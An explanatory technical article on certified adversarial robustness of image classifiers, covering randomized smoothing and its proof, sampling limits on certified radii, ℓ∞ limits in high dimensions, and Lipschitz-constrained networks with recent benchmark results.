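No query-based test can rule out a hidden adversarial region in an arbitrary classifier. But a tester can use randomized smoothing to turn the classifier into a new one whose predictions cannot change suddenly, and certify the new one by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this method, improving on earlier, looser ones.

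### A vote among noisy copies

The method starts with any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the class that f predicts most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + E) = c ), with E drawn from N(0, σ²I)

If the winning class at x₀ has probability p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

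R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the prediction of g. For example, p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 give a radius of 1.16.

With σ = 0.25, classifier B from the two-dimensional example has p = Φ(3.6) and a certified radius of exactly 0.90, which is the distance to its flat boundary. Classifier A's small failing disc is only 0.10 away, but its certified radius is 0.80 because just 0.07% of the noisy copies of x₀ land in the disc. This radius is correct for the smoothed version of A, which has no adversarial example in the disc. Even at the disc's centre, 99.9% of the noisy copies fall outside it, so the majority vote doesn't change.

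### Why the vote changes slowly

The proof compares the noisy copies of x₀ with those of a perturbed input x₀ + δ:

1. The noisy copies of x₀ form a cloud, and the region where f predicts class c contains a share p of it. Moving the input by δ shifts the cloud without changing its shape.
2. The tester knows p but not the shape of the region. The worst shape is the one that loses the largest share when the cloud moves. Cohen and colleagues show that it has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with class c on the near side.
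3. To contain a share p of the first cloud, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x₀. After the shift it is closer to the centre of the cloud by ‖δ‖, so the region contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the second cloud.
4. Every other shape keeps at least this share. Class c therefore still has more than half the votes as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any f. The proof does not require f to be smooth or even continuous, so the bound also holds for networks with masked gradients or planted backdoors.

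*GREAT Score* (2023) derives a simpler limit on p itself, which can change at a rate of at most √(2/π)/σ as the input moves. This limit can never certify a radius of more than about 0.63σ, even when the vote is unanimous. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) explains that the limits on p and Φ⁻¹(p) agree when the vote is close, but the limit on Φ⁻¹(p) is much better otherwise.

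Ford and colleagues could use the same formula only to predict the distance to the nearest error for an ordinary network. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

### How many votes a certificate needs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with label queries:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the likely winner.
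2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate an exact binomial lower bound on p, with an error chance of α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a class chosen for doing well in one sample tends to look too strong in it.

The number of votes limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.81σ, even if f predicts the same class everywhere:

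| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues round up to 4σ the largest radius that 100,000 votes can guarantee, but a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 votes. A radius of 8σ would take about 10¹⁶.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows this limit on MNIST. With σ = 0.25, ordinary randomized smoothing certifies 69% of images at radius 0.75 and the best method certifies 96.9%, but no method certifies any at radius 1.0. The largest certifiable radius at this noise level is 0.80 with 10,000 votes and 0.95 with 100,000, so the zeros come from the sample size and are not evidence about the networks' robustness.

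Adaptive multilevel splitting, the method of Webb and colleagues, can estimate a failure probability of 10⁻¹², which would correspond to a radius of 7σ, beyond the cap. Cohen and colleagues decided against using it because it appeared to lack a formal high-probability guarantee. An estimate of p that is too high would give a false certificate.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, not to f. Anyone who certifies the vote but then runs the original network alone has no guarantee, as classifier A shows, so every prediction needs its own vote. On ImageNet, voting over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per image, and the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An opponent can also make the classifier abstain more often by using a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which makes the vote nearly even.

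A certified prediction can also be wrong, because a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that a certified wrong answer is guaranteed to stay wrong for nearby inputs. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that this risk makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes significantly more samples. The second claim is overstated, because lowering the error chance to one in a billion reduces the cap for 100,000 votes only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, and tripling the votes would restore it.

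Their objection to the computing time is stronger. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its radii on held-out data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a locally linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times faster. Unlike the original proof, the first method depends on a calibration set that resembles the inputs, and the second depends on the linear approximation being good.

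Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because f has to recognise very noisy images. Training f on noisy images helps, but more noise still costs accuracy. These were the 2019 results for 500 ImageNet images:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

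With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change 100 pixel values by 25 steps out of 255 each. The noise is far longer than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, the cap of 3.81σ is 7% of the noise's typical length.

### Large images and ℓ∞ distance

A perturbation that changes every pixel value by up to 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on an ImageNet photograph. Certifying these lengths with 100,000 votes requires a σ of at least 0.46 for the CIFAR-10 image and 3.2 for the photograph. The standard deviation of the noise on the photograph would be more than three times the range of a pixel value.

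Other noise distributions do not help much. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that if noise guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, its variance in at least 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. This is because the noise distribution must change very little under every permitted shift. The longest shifts in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, and many of them are at right angles to one another, so the distribution has to be wide in many directions. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is almost optimal. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent in each coordinate.

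The limit is less severe for images whose extra pixels only add resolution. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of the photograph would shrink it to the size of a CIFAR-10 image and reduce the noise from 3.2 to 0.46, the same level as before. Noise of 0.46 is still nearly half the pixel range, and it is enough only if the votes are unanimous.

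### The condition behind the guarantee

Smoothing and CLEVER both calculate a safe distance by dividing a margin, which is how far a score is from changing the prediction, by the maximum slope, which is the fastest rate at which that score can change. CLEVER computes the margin exactly from the network's output and estimates the maximum slope by sampling gradients. Smoothing estimates the margin from an average of sampled votes, and the choice of noise fixes the maximum slope at 1/σ before any sampling. A binomial bound limits the error in the average of votes, but no comparable bound limits the error in a sampled maximum, because the samples may miss the steepest point.

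Sampling can support a worst-case claim only if we know, independently of the samples, some limit on how the function varies. The measured score then determines how far the guarantee extends. Without such a limit, the earlier proof about hidden regions applies.

The proof fails if σ can change between x₀ and a nearby input, because the votes at the two points then come from different noise distributions. So σ can't simply be chosen separately for each input, even though some images tolerate more noise than others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certifies that the choice does not change nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and their error probabilities add. Inference takes about 60% more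 computation.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The limit on variation can also come from the network's design. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually too loose to be useful. If one layer stretches some direction tenfold and the next stretches a different direction tenfold, the product is 100, even if the two layers together never stretch any direction that much.

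Designers avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1. As Luo and colleagues explain, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves ℓ2 distances exactly, and common activation functions such as ReLU never increase them. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and a single score query certifies an ℓ2 radius of

margin / √2

The √2 appears because the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the vector of scores. The certificate requires no sampling and applies to the network itself.

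The training also has to produce large margins, or the certified radii will be valid but very small. A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers on one image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

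The Lipschitz constant has to be a true upper bound. Some designs calculate it with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore underestimates the constant and makes the radius too large, as an underestimate in CLEVER does. *Lipschitz Thinking* also describes a formal check of one certifier, GloRo, that exposed exploitable flaws in its code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

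Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Modified versions do, but *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt, the network that Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026, has the best results among networks with a built-in constant. It keeps its weight matrices orthogonal during training and has up to two billion parameters. Its strongest ℓ2 results include:

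| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR networks were also trained on artificially generated images. These radii are small. An ℓ2 length of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps in one pixel value, but only about two-thirds of a step per value if the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

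The best earlier network of this kind, BRONet from 2025, reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet at radius 36/255. LipNeXt beats it on ImageNet by half a percentage point and has about 23 times as many parameters, although BRONet used generated images there and LipNeXt did not. The gain over the previous best is larger at radius 1, where LipNeXt raises it from 14.2% to 22.4%.

Smoothing still certifies more ImageNet images at that radius. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% in 2019, though with a 0.1% chance of error per certificate. Later versions use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. This improves accuracy but can be slow, and one such method took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained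 one network to both remove the noise and classify. Compared with an earlier diffusion-based method, it improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3% on average across radii, and by up to 11.6% at larger ones, while reducing the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85. Sun and colleagues report relative gains over earlier methods with input-dependent noise of 15.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 17.1% on ImageNet at radius 1.
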